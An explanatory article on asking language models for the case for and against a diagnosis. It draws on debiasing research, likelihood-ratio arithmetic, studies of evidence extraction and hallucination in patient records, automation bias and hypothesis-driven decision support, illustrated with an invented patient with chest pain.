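# Using language models to argue for and against a diagnosis

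## What it means to ask a model for the case for and against a diagnosis

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from a large body of text and writes text in reply to a request, called a prompt. A doctor using one for diagnosis usually asks for the most likely condition or for a differential diagnosis, which is a list of the conditions that could explain the patient's findings, usually ranked by likelihood. The doctor can also ask for the strongest case that the patient has a certain condition and, in a separate prompt, the strongest case that the patient does not, then read both before deciding. The two texts together make a two-sided argument, whereas a one-sided explanation gives reasons only for the answer the model recommends.

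An invented patient, a 58-year-old woman, comes to an emergency department short of breath and with a sharp pain on the right side of her chest when she breathes in. Her doctor suspects a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that has travelled to the lung, usually from a vein in the leg, and blocked an artery there. A large one can kill within hours. A scan would confirm or rule out a clot, but it takes time and exposes her to radiation, so the doctor first wants to judge how likely a clot is. According to the notes, the breathlessness began two days ago, she has had a cough with yellow sputum for four days, and she took a nine-hour flight ten days ago. Her temperature is 37.9°C, her pulse is 104 beats a minute (fast) and her oxygen saturation is 93% (a little low). Her calves look normal. She has never had a clot, has no cancer and has had no recent operation.

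The doctor tries three prompts. The replies below are invented too, and much shorter than real ones.

The first prompt is "What is the most likely diagnosis?" A model might return: "Pneumonia is most likely, given the raised temperature, the cough with sputum and the pain on one side. Pulmonary embolism and viral pleurisy are alternatives."

The second is "Make the strongest case that this patient has a pulmonary embolism." This time the model writes, "Sudden breathlessness with pain on breathing in, a fast pulse and low oxygen are the classic picture of a clot in the lung. She took a long flight ten days ago. A mild fever is common with a clot and is not evidence against one."

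The third is "Make the strongest case that this patient does not have a pulmonary embolism." The doctor then reads, "Cough, yellow sputum and fever point to an infection, which also explains the fast pulse and the low oxygen. The cough came before the breathlessness. Neither calf is swollen, and she has no history of clots, cancer or surgery."

The patient's details were the same for the second and third prompts. Both responses use the fast pulse and low oxygen as evidence, one for a clot and the other against it. Either argument, read alone, would sound like the work of a competent colleague, but the one for a clot leaves out the sputum and the one against it leaves out the flight.

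### Why a doctor would want the opposite case

Doctors often miss a diagnosis because they never think of the right condition or because they settle on a wrong one too early, according to earlier work reviewed in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*. Settling too early is called premature closure, and it is harmful because the conditions a doctor has in mind determine which questions the doctor asks. A doctor who has decided on pneumonia may never learn that the patient recently took a long flight, which raises the risk of a blood clot in the lung. *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* collects evidence that doctors anchor on their first hypothesis, look selectively for information that supports it, and sometimes distort the information they get to fit it.

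Psychologists had a remedy for this before language models existed. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, argued that several biases come from people's failure to consider possibilities at odds with their current beliefs, a failure they credited Francis Bacon with noticing first. Their two experiments examined how people take in new evidence about social issues and how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Some participants were told to consider the opposite, or were given materials that made the opposite possibility stand out. Others were told to be as fair and unbiased as possible. In both experiments, considering the opposite corrected judgement more than the appeal to fairness did. A plausible reason is that asking people to think of why they might be wrong gives them a specific task, while people who already feel fair have nothing to do differently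 when told to be fair.

Zenker (2018) lists a related technique, the devil's advocate, among the ways of debiasing legal decisions and describes it as reminding people that the opposite standpoint is possible. The technique also works on estimates. In 2000 Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer reported that experts were less swayed by an anchor, a number they had been given, when they listed arguments against it. The effects of the anchor and the counter-arguments were additive, which means that the counter-arguments moved estimates away from the anchor but did not stop it from influencing them.

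In that study the experts wrote the counter-arguments themselves. A doctor who prompts a model reads counter-arguments that the model wrote, which is closer to the other method Lord and colleagues used, giving people materials that made the opposite stand out. The older experiments do not show whether reading an objection helps more or less than working one out. Working one out may help more, but a model can supply an objection that the doctor would never have found.

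It is also unclear why the technique works. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* offers two explanations that have little to do with weighing evidence better. People who face two opposed possibilities may choose a position between them, or they may feel less certain and move toward the middle of the scale. If either is right, a two-sided argument would help a doctor who is sure of a wrong diagnosis but harm one who is sure of a correct diagnosis.

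### How well it has worked in medicine

Medical educators developed their own procedure, called deliberate reflection, which is much like the three prompts. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* describes how doctors read a case and give a first diagnosis. They then list the findings that support it, the findings that count against it, and the findings they would expect if it were true but do not see. Next, they name alternative diagnoses and repeat these steps for each. The list of missing findings is easy to forget. For the invented patient, it would include a swollen calf, which many patients with a clot have but she does not.

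Reflection has the best record of the techniques in this family, though the others have weak records. Monash Health's *Cognitive Bias Scoping Review* (2020) summarises a systematic review by Prakash and colleagues, who judged the results clear in only 5 of 44 studies of cognitive interventions and found that only reflection succeeded. Staal, Hooftman and Gunput (2022), in *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*, pooled 26 studies and estimated a small gain in accuracy. Some trials found no benefit, including *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes another, in which Sherbino taught medical students to stop and reason deliberately and saw no fall in their errors. Small effects are normal for this kind of training outside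 medicine too. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025) combined 54 randomised trials in educational settings and found an average improvement of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

*A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) reports a trial that tested a technique close to "consider the opposite" on clinicians. Participants solved ten short cases, each written to lead the reader into a particular bias. After every case, half of them had to work through an on-screen checklist called SLOW, which stood for "Sure?", "Look/Lacking/Link", "Opposite" and "Worst case scenario". Those who used the checklist got an average of 2.8 cases right, and those who didn't got 3.1, a difference well within chance.

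This is weaker evidence against the idea than it looks. O'Sullivan and Schofield had calculated that they needed about 168 participants but ended with 76, because most of those who started gave up or clicked through. The checklist group did not take significantly longer over the cases, so many may not have reflected at all. In separate interviews, 20 doctors and students thought aloud while solving the cases, most of them with the checklist. The "Opposite" prompt led many who had gone wrong to reconsider and add precautions. Their plans were safer, though their first diagnoses were not necessarily more accurate. That could matter most for the woman with chest pain, because a doctor who still believes she has pneumonia can order the scan anyway.

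A more basic objection is that bias may be the wrong target. *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* says that attempts to protect doctors by improving their reasoning process "have largely failed", and reports an experiment that tried to give them relevant knowledge instead. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) also reads the literature as showing that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as biases do. A doctor who does not know that a clot can cause fever gains little from a reminder to think again, but a language model could tell her that it can. On that view, the case for asking a model is stronger than the record of debiasing suggests, because the model supplies knowledge as well as the reminder. Sánchez expects AI to help most when it supplies relevant knowledge and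 helps the doctor distinguish between competing conditions without adding to her mental load, but found no study that had tested this directly.

### Programs that give reasons, and how doctors use them now

Software gave reasons for its diagnoses before language models existed. DXplain, which Barnett and colleagues described in 1987, took a patient's findings and returned a ranked list of diseases with reasons for each, so a doctor could see why even a disease near the bottom was on the list. *Counting Clues* (Jia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) cites comparisons in which DXplain still did better than the language models of the time on unpublished cases.

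Language models tend to confirm the hypothesis a clinician brings to them, which Guiducci, Saulle and colleagues (2026) call the "acquiescence problem" in *Dialogical AI for Cognitive Bias Mitigation in Medical Diagnosis*. Their prototype, Diagnostic Dialogue, lets the user choose among three roles for the model: guiding the doctor through structured reasoning, asking probing questions, or acting as a "Red Team Partner", a devil's advocate that presents alternatives and the evidence for them. So far they have tried the system on selected complex cases at a surgical centre in Tuscany and compared the dialogues with ordinary model use. They have not run a controlled trial, so whether it improves diagnoses is unknown.

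It is harder to establish what doctors do without such a system. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (Dreher, Sauer and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent study. It reports interviews with 17 German doctors training in general practice, conducted between March and June 2026. Eight of them used AI daily and seven several times a week, mostly ChatGPT or the AI features of Amboss, a medical reference service. Fourteen used it as a source of ideas, typically for a differential diagnosis, and nine used it to check an assessment they had already formed. One trainee said that in a hospital you call the senior physician, but in a practice you are on your own and more inclined to ask the AI.

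Advocates of reflection would recommend roughly this habit of forming a view first and consulting the model second. But the trainees often consulted it for confirmation. Eleven said that AI made them feel less uncertain, and nine spoke of false security. One said that a suggestively worded question gets the most fitting answer, which is not necessarily the right one. Six described questioning the model about its answers or "discussing" with it. This was the closest the trainees came to asking for the opposite case, and none of the categories that Dreher and colleagues drew from the interviews describes a deliberate request for arguments on both sides. The sample was seventeen volunteers, nearly all of them frequent users, so it cannot show how common these habits are among doctors. It does show that some trainees already form a view before consulting a model and question its answers.

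### What a convincing argument is worth

Suppose the doctor reads the case for a clot and finds it convincing. How much more likely is a clot now?

A model that a doctor tells to argue for a clot will do so whether or not the patient has one. To judge how strongly the argument counts as evidence, the doctor would need to know how often such arguments convince readers when the patient has a clot and how often they do when she doesn't. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a finding is in patients with the condition than in patients without it. In this case, the unusual "finding" is that the model produced an argument that convinced the reader.

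Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that 300 of 2,000 similar patients have a clot, so the probability of a clot is 15% before the doctor reads anything. Suppose also that the doctor finds the model's case for a clot convincing for 95% of the patients who have one (285) and 90% of those who don't (1,530). Of these 1,815 patients, 15.7% have a clot, which is hardly more than before. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or 1.06.

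The general rule uses odds, the probability of a clot divided by the probability of no clot:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

If the probability of a clot is 15% beforehand, the odds are 0.15 / 0.85, or 0.176. A likelihood ratio of 1.06 raises the odds to about 0.19, a probability of about 16%. If the case for a clot were convincing in 90% of patients who have one and 30% of those who don't, the ratio would be 3, which would raise the odds to 0.53 and the probability to about 35%.

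| Case convinces if there is a clot | Case convinces if there is none | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a clot if the case convinces | Probability of a clot if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 16% | 8% |
| 90% | 30% | 3 | 35% | 2% |

In the first row, a convincing case barely changes the probability of a clot, but an unconvincing one cuts it by almost half, as the last column shows. The failure is informative because the advocate nearly always makes a convincing case, but it would happen in only 185 of the 2,000 patients. As a model learns to argue well for any conclusion, both percentages rise towards 100 and the ratio falls towards 1, so a convincing case becomes less informative. The first row also has the higher success rate among patients who do have a clot, so a developer who tested the model only on them would prefer the worse advocate.

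The findings cited in an argument may still be informative even when the existence of the argument is not. Suppose, again for illustration, that a recent long flight is twice as common among patients with a clot as among similar patients without one. If the doctor had overlooked the flight and learns of it from the model's case for a clot, the odds double and the probability rises from 15% to 26%. A doctor who read only that case would stop there. If the doctor then learns from the case against that the patient has yellow sputum, and this is half as common with a clot as without, the probability returns to 15%. This calculation treats the two findings as independent.

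The argument helps only if the doctor hasn't already counted the finding. If the original 15% estimate took the flight into account, a paragraph about the flight adds no new evidence, however well written, and raising the estimate again would count the flight twice.

Findings can help identify a diagnosis even without an argument. Jia and colleagues tested this with a program that writes no prose. They had a language model extract five findings from each of 719 medical exam questions, then scored the five answer options by how often each diagnosis appeared near those findings in a huge collection of text. The program answered 46.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 20% expected from guessing. A small language model trained on the same collection scored 44.1%. That model is far weaker than the ones doctors use today, so the similar scores don't show how the program would compare with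 current systems.

### Judging the argument and its reader

An argument can be good or bad in several ways that are easy to confuse. The percentages in the table measure plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to its reader, and a false argument can seem very convincing.

An argument is faithful to the record if every finding it cites is in the patient's record and is described correctly. The sample case for a clot is unfaithful because it opens with "sudden breathlessness", while the notes record only that the breathlessness began two days ago. Sudden onset suggests a clot, so the error helps the side the model was arguing for, and a busy doctor could easily miss it. A faithful argument can still mislead by omission, as the case against does when it leaves out the flight.

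A separate question is whether a model's explanation is faithful to the model, meaning that the reasons it gives are the ones that produced its answer. This question applies to the first prompt, where the model chose pneumonia and gave reasons. It also applies to a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes out before or with its answer, and researchers have devised tests for whether such reasoning can be believed. The question applies less to the second and third prompts, where the model concluded that there was a clot because the prompt told it to, so no list of findings could be the true cause of that conclusion.

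Over-reliance is when a reader follows wrong advice, and under-reliance is when a reader rejects correct advice. An explanation that makes doctors accept all advice more readily reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance, so a good explanation has to make correct advice look better than wrong advice. Sánchez reports a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, doctors without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. Under-reliance could explain why doctors with GPT-4 scored lower than the model alone, although they may also have asked it less useful questions than the researchers did.

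Calibration is the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right. When a well-calibrated doctor is 80% confident in a diagnosis, it is correct about 80% of the time. *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* (Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues, 2019) links poor calibration to premature closure, because overconfident doctors tend to stop considering other diagnoses. The false security that the German trainees described is a calibration concern, because agreement from a model raised their confidence whether or not it made them more accurate.

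Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice even when other information contradicts it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with 27 radiologists, who read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category, a standard grade that guides the patient's next steps. Each image came with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The radiologists saw every image and could have overruled any suggestion.

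| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the drop in accuracy but did not prevent it. The group sizes come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the radiological society that published the study, and five is a small number to support a claim about experts. A larger limitation is that, as Diagnostic Imaging reported, the researchers did not compare these readings with readings made without AI. The drop therefore shows how much worse the radiologists did with bad advice than with good advice, but not how they would have done alone.

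The readers saw a category and a heat map (a coloured overlay on the image), but no written argument. Dratsch later suggested that safeguards might include teaching users how a system reasons, showing them its confidence and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Written reasons could be such a safeguard, but they could also make users rely on the system more, as seven of the 17 German trainees feared. One said that when the answers arrive already very elaborate, you tend to rely on them and question them less.

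## Pulling evidence for a suspected diagnosis out of patient records

The invented patient's notes fit in a paragraph, but real records are much longer. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) studied 5,000 hospital stays whose notes averaged about 580 sentences per stay. A model has to find the relevant evidence in a record like that before it can argue for or against a diagnosis.

Radiologists often interpret scans knowing little about the patient's history, because they don't have time to read the notes. *Retrieving Evidence from EHRs with LLMs* (Ahsan, McInerney and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which a radiologist names a suspected diagnosis and a language model searches the patient's notes for evidence supporting it. The resulting explanation is one-sided, because the model doesn't look for evidence against the diagnosis.

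### Asking in two steps

The system looks for signs that the patient has the condition now and for risk factors for it. For bleeding inside the skull, a scan report of fresh blood is a sign, and taking blood thinners after recent brain surgery is a risk factor.

For each note, the program first sends the model the question "Is the patient at risk of [diagnosis]?" and accepts only yes or no. It sends a second prompt, "Based on the note, why is the patient at risk of [diagnosis]?", only if the model answers yes. A similar pair of prompts covers whether the patient has the condition and, if so, what the signs are.

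Ahsan and colleagues used Flan-T5 XXL and Mistral-Instruct, which a hospital could run on its own computers, as privacy rules required. Both are far weaker than current models. The researchers asked the models about conditions the patients did not have. When a single prompt requested both an answer and an explanation, Flan-T5 correctly answered no for only 7.5% of 40 notes and Mistral-Instruct for 27.9%. When asked in two steps, both models answered no for all 40. That is a large improvement, but a sample of 40 can't rule out an error rate of up to about 7%, which would mean seven false alarms for a patient with 100 notes.

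With another version of the prompt, which included two worked examples, the model found evidence for almost every diagnosis that patients did not have. When asked about encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain, in a patient with a feeding tube in the small intestine, the model wrote that the tube could be "pulled out of the body and into the brain". Ahsan and colleagues suspected that the prompt biased the model towards supporting whatever diagnosis it named. When they told the model to write "N/A" if there was no evidence, it wrote "N/A" most of the time.

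### What radiologists thought of the evidence

The comparison was an older search method built on ClinicalBERT, a small model that turns sentences into lists of numbers so that a program can find similar ones. For each diagnosis, the method copied the 20 sentences in the patient's notes that were closest to a list of risk factors. Because it only copied text, it could return irrelevant sentences but could not invent evidence.

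Three radiologists with 8 to 25 years of experience rated the evidence for 16 patient-diagnosis pairs. Half the pairs came from the emergency room of a Boston hospital and half from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records. The radiologists imagined that a scan had made them suspect the diagnosis, then judged whether each piece of evidence was in the note and whether it was useful.

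| System | Rated useful, MIMIC-III | Rated useful, Boston hospital | Invented, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Instruct | 47.7% | 59.0% | 4.9% |
| Flan-T5 | 41.5% | 48.4% | 9.4% |
| ClinicalBERT search | 34.4% | 39.7% | Not possible |

Some of the invented findings were ones a doctor would expect. When the query was demyelination, the loss of the insulation around nerve fibres, Flan-T5's output included numbness and tingling in the arms and legs, which are typical symptoms but weren't in the notes. Because findings like these fit the diagnosis, medical knowledge doesn't help a reader catch the error, and the reader has to check the notes.

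Ahsan and colleagues also tested whether the model's confidence could help identify invented evidence. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text it writes, and the researchers combined these probabilities into a score for each piece of evidence. In a random pair of one genuine and one invented item, the genuine item would have the higher score more than 90% of the time. A program could therefore hide low-scoring evidence, but any cut-off would also hide some genuine evidence, and the 90% figure is based on only about 20 invented items.

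The models also missed many relevant notes. In a separate test, radiologists marked 200 notes that contained evidence for a diagnosis the patient later received. The ClinicalBERT search found 80.4% of them, Flan-T5 found 70.0%, and Mistral-Instruct, whose evidence the radiologists rated most useful, found 58.2%.

### Giving each finding its own contribution

A list of findings doesn't tell the doctor how much each one matters or which way it points. McInerney, Flynn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reducing Diagnostic Errors with Interpretable Risk Prediction*, added this for three conditions in intensive care: cancer, pneumonia and pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs). Flan-T5 collected short snippets of evidence with the same two-step prompts, plus questions about risk factors that a clinician had listed. A neural additive model then scored each snippet separately and combined the scores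 with simple arithmetic:

log odds after = log odds before + average score of the snippets

The prior log odds come from how common the condition is. A positive score raises the estimated risk and a negative one lowers it. Each score works much like a weight of evidence, the logarithm of a finding's likelihood ratio.

In a made-up example, 20% of patients have pneumonia, so the log odds start at −1.39. A snippet about a dense patch on the chest X-ray scores +3.0, one about fever scores +1.5, and one about a normal white cell count scores −1.5. Their average is +1.0, which raises the log odds to −0.39, or a probability of 40%. The doctor can see that the X-ray raised the estimate most and that the white cell count lowered it.

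True weights of evidence are added, not averaged, so an irrelevant finding, which has a weight of zero, changes nothing. In the average that McInerney and colleagues used, three irrelevant snippets with scores of zero would cut the probability from 40% to 29%. They chose an average because the number of snippets varied between patients and averaging worked better. They also noticed that individual scores seemed too large, possibly because strong snippets had to offset those that contributed nothing, and they asked clinicians to judge mainly the direction of each score.

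Because the additive model scores each snippet separately, it can't give two findings extra weight when they appear together. This reduced accuracy only slightly. Given the full notes, the additive model ranked a patient with a condition above one without it 79.5% of the time, compared with 79.6% for the best model whose predictions couldn't be broken down into separate scores. When the additive model used Flan-T5's snippets instead, the figure fell to 73.3%, so the snippets had left out information that helped predict the diagnosis.

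### When evidence changed a clinician's mind

Four clinicians tested the system on 24 cases. They spent about three minutes on each patient's chart and rated each condition as unlikely, somewhat likely or very likely. Then they saw the predictions and the snippets, starting with the snippets that moved the prediction most in either direction. They rated about 38% of these snippets useful, compared with 24% of snippets ranked by the language model's confidence and 26% of sentences copied straight from the notes and ranked by the additive model.

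The evidence changed a clinician's estimate in only seven cases. In two, the clinician raised the estimate for a condition that later notes confirmed. The other five changes were also mostly increases, but later notes did not confirm those conditions. McInerney and colleagues concluded that the evidence might raise recall (the share of patients with a condition whom the doctor identifies) but lower precision (the share of suspected patients who have it).

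Here is what such a trade could look like among 100 patients, 20 of whom have pneumonia. The numbers are only an illustration.

| | Suspected, with pneumonia | Suspected, without pneumonia | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 12 | 3 | 60% | 80% |
| After the evidence | 16 | 9 | 80% | 64% |

The doctor catches four more cases of pneumonia and wrongly suspects six more patients. Most doctors would accept that trade-off if the next step is a chest X-ray, but six unnecessary biopsies for suspected cancer would be harder to justify.

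Seven changes are too few to show that this trade-off is real. Both successes came from the version that used the language model's confidence to order the snippets, not from the additive model's ranking. Some of the apparent mistakes also look reasonable. One clinician raised the estimate for cancer after reading about a history of CLL, a type of leukaemia, and another raised the estimate for pneumonia after reading that an X-ray had shown it. The study counted both as unconfirmed because a language model had not extracted those diagnoses from later notes. The clinicians checked the diagnoses it did extract and found about 80% or more correct, but they did not look for ones it had missed. The loss of precision may therefore be smaller than it seems.

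### Why a request for support distorts the record

The question "Why is the patient at risk of a stroke?" assumes that the patient is at risk. If the note contains no reason, the model still has to answer, and it is likely to write a typical risk factor for stroke. This would explain why so many of the inventions were plausible. The yes-or-no step helps because it lets the model answer "no" before it has to explain anything.

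That step can also hide evidence against the diagnosis. In one case in the 2023 study, the suspected diagnosis was demyelination, which can look like a glioma (a type of brain tumour) on a scan. A radiologist preferred the old ClinicalBERT search because it had copied sentences from a pathology report saying that demyelination was less likely and that the findings fitted a glioma. A program that first checks whether the report shows demyelination would correctly conclude that it doesn't and move on, so the radiologist would never see the most important document in the record.

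Other errors distort real information in the record. McInerney and colleagues had a clinician check 42 snippets that Flan-T5 had written in its own words, and five were wholly or partly invented. In one, the model wrote that the patient had a history of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, when the note had only listed sepsis as something to rule out. In another, it reported a bleeding colon lesion that the patient no longer had. Clinicians had rated three of the five useful.

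More recently, *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* found similar errors when raters checked summaries of phone calls about heart attack patients. Several times, the model wrote that a patient had received a drug when the doctor on the phone had said only that it was being considered or was ready to give. When a prompt asks for one side of a case, turning a possibility into a fact can make that side look much stronger.

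### How often newer systems invent and omit

Researchers usually measure a text's faithfulness to the patient's record by breaking the text into single claims and checking each one. *VeriFact* (2025) labels each claim as Supported, Not Supported or Not Addressed by the record. This method catches invented claims but misses findings the text leaves out, because it checks only the claims the text makes.

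Published error rates differ widely, partly because some studies count errors by sentence and others count the summaries that contain an error. Asgari and colleagues, whose results appear in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, examined 12,999 sentences and found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, found hallucinations in 42% of GPT-4's summaries and omissions in 47%. These results are more compatible than they look, because if 1.47% of sentences are hallucinated and errors are independent, about 36% of 30-sentence summaries contain at least one hallucination.

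Some later evaluations found fewer inventions. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) had clinicians assess 147 summaries, in which the clinicians flagged 5 inventions and 46 omissions. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 patient visits from 2024 at Kenyan clinics whose record system included a language model. They found inventions in 3.4% of visits, most often wrongly expanded abbreviations or incorrect drug names. *CuraView* (2026) reports a much higher rate, 29% of sentences, in discharge summaries by an older medical model, but another language model judged the sentences and no physician confirmed its judgments.

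Omissions remain common. Lin and colleagues trained a program on summaries written by doctors, so that it learned which sentences doctors tend to include. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarise 25 hospital stays and used the program to suggest up to ten important omissions from each summary. Two clinicians reviewed the suggestions independently. They agreed on at least one clinically meaningful omission in 24 of the 25 summaries, and on an average of 2.8 per summary. At least one of them confirmed an average of 5.6 per summary, so they often disagreed about what a summary should contain.

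What counts as an omission also depends on the question. A doctor summarising a case of pneumonia could reasonably leave out a long flight, but an argument for a blood clot should include it. Lin and colleagues suggest adapting their program to the clinical question as a next step. Models may omit less when the diagnosis is already known. In *EviDx* (2026), physicians audited the evidence that a model-assisted process had selected from 100 cases. They judged that 13 cases had minor omissions and none had major ones. The process was given the correct diagnosis, which a doctor in an emergency department would not have.

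Most of these rates come from ordinary summaries, where the prompt doesn't favour a conclusion. Asking a model for the strongest case that a patient has a clot could produce more omissions and inventions, all favouring that diagnosis.

### Checking the argument against its source

The simplest check is to link each claim to its source sentence in the record. Ahsan and colleagues highlighted the sentences in a note that most resembled the model's evidence. If the highlighted text didn't match, the radiologist had to read the whole note, which the system was supposed to make unnecessary. *Large language models in healthcare*, a review of the field, also warns that verifying a model's output can take as much time as the model saves.

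Exact quotations are easier to check because a program can search the record for the same words. The system in *EviGen* (Li, Burre and colleagues, 2026) gives each finding a positive or negative score, as McInerney's model does, and attaches a word-for-word quotation and the number of the note it came from. In one task, the system used hospital discharge notes to predict death within a year. Each explanation contained five quotations and passed only if all five matched the notes they cited.

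When GPT-4o-mini wrote the explanations, 25% passed with the full record, 34% with passages selected by a standard search, and 73% with passages selected by Li and colleagues' system. If errors are independent, a 73% pass rate means that about 94% of individual quotations were correct. But with the larger Llama 3.1 70B, the standard search did about as well as their system on this task. A failed quotation may be a paraphrase rather than an invention, and newer models may copy more accurately.

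An accurate quotation can still be misleading. If a note says "rule out sepsis", a model can quote only the word "sepsis" and pass the test. Li and colleagues had a second model check whether the reasoning followed from each quotation, but it was given only the explanation, not the original note, so it could not detect that surrounding words were missing. The record itself may also be wrong. In the Kenyan study, 67 harmful recommendations from the model ended up in the final documentation, where a later search could quote them accurately.

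Citations can also make readers less careful. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) cites research showing that readers often treat a citation as proof. Li and colleagues warn that a fluent, well-cited explanation could cause automation bias even when the explanation is wrong.

Checking quotations can't reveal what an argument left out, so the doctor also needs a separate search for evidence against the diagnosis. In the demyelination case, the pathology report would have been a relevant answer to "What in this record suggests that the patient does not have demyelination?" It makes sense to ask this in a new conversation, where the model can't see the argument it has already written. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) describes a related design in which one model session proposes a diagnosis and another reviews it. The reviewer either accepts the diagnosis or waits for more evidence,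 and has to copy passages that a program can check against the record. However, the reviewer is meant to judge the proposal rather than make the strongest case against it.

A search for contrary evidence can also return made-up findings, so it needs the same yes-or-no step and exact quotations. For the woman with chest pain, it should return the yellow sputum and the normal calves. If it also returned a normal result from a blood test for clots, when nobody had ordered one, the doctor might cancel the scan.

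## Showing evidence for each hypothesis instead of a recommendation

Most decision-support software recommends an answer and then explains why it is right. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-Driven Decision Support* (Miller, 2023) proposes leaving out the recommendation. In this approach, which Miller calls evaluative AI, a person chooses a hypothesis, such as a diagnosis a radiologist suspects, and the system supplies evidence for and against it. If the evidence weighs against it, the person can examine another. The system may narrow down the options, but it does not have to pick one. *A Beautiful Mind* (2025) calls such tools "pre-conclusive" because the user draws the conclusion.

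Miller introduces the idea with two imaginary friends who both have excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you the right decision and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are planning and gives you the evidence for and against it, but never gives you an answer. When Miller asked the audience at a talk which friend they preferred, only three of more than 100 people chose Bluster. The audience was choosing in the abstract, though, and Miller expects many people to choose the option that takes less work when they have a real task.

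### Why Miller thinks recommendations fail

Miller starts from how people make decisions. When people notice something puzzling, they think of possible causes, look for evidence for and against each one, and settle for now on the cause that fits best. Philosophers call this abductive reasoning. Miller combines it with the Data/Frame theory, which the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues built from studies of experts. According to that theory, experts intuitively reach a short list of likely explanations and then go through them one at a time, and the good ones look for evidence against each explanation as well as for it.

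Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists by Rudolph. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then tested it by looking for evidence against it. A doctor who suspects a blood clot therefore needs help testing her suspicion and doesn't have to suppress it. Miller also warns against tools that try to override an expert's intuition.

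If a program recommends a diagnosis of pneumonia for the woman with chest pain, the doctor has to work out why it gave that answer as well as what is wrong with the patient. An explanation of the program's reasoning helps with the first question, but the doctor's job is to answer the second.

Miller also thinks the usual explanations are too one-sided to help when a doctor disagrees with the recommendation. They give reasons for the recommended answer and against the alternatives, so a doctor who favours an alternative learns nothing about its strengths. Many people barely read explanations, and he cites experiments in which those who did read them became overconfident, even when the explanations contained no useful information.

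Other researchers have tried to make people engage by having them decide before they see the recommendation, or by making them wait for it. Miller reports that this slightly reduced over-reliance but did not significantly improve performance, and that participants liked it least of the designs they tried. In his view, this approach is still like Bluster because it gives a recommendation, only later.

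The evidence for Miller's view that people engage little with explanations is mixed, as he acknowledges. Some experiments found that explanations improved decisions, and most of those that found little engagement used members of the public with little at stake. People who ignore explanations might also ignore the evidence his proposal would show them. He argues that they will engage more because they will have more control over what they see and can follow a process that comes naturally, but he calls the risk "very real". He recommends evaluative AI only for decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable for the result and has time to explore.

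His example is a mock-up of a screen for diagnosing skin lesions, which highlights three of seven possible diagnoses. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, sees that the lesion's position on the back, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support the diagnosis, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. Highlighting three diagnoses is still a form of advice, though, and a doctor could fixate on them just as on a single answer.

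### Adding up the evidence

Miller lists weight of evidence among the existing methods that could supply this kind of display. For a single finding, the formula is:

weight of evidence = log [P(finding given disease) / P(finding given no disease)]

To combine several findings, the doctor adds their weights to the log odds she started with.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the woman with chest pain has a 15% probability of a clot before the doctor considers her oxygen level or her sputum. Low oxygen occurs in 60% of patients with a clot and 20% of similar patients without one, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. Yellow sputum occurs in 15% of patients with a clot and 30% of those without, which gives a ratio of 0.5. The weights below are the natural logarithms of these ratios.

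| | Likelihood ratio | Weight | Log odds so far | Probability of a clot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before either finding | – | – | −1.73 | 15% |
| Low oxygen | 3 | +1.10 | −0.64 | 35% |
| Yellow sputum | 0.5 | −0.69 | −1.33 | 21% |

The sum is correct only if the findings are independent within each group. Among patients with a clot, those with low oxygen must be as likely as the rest to have yellow sputum, and the same must hold among patients without a clot.

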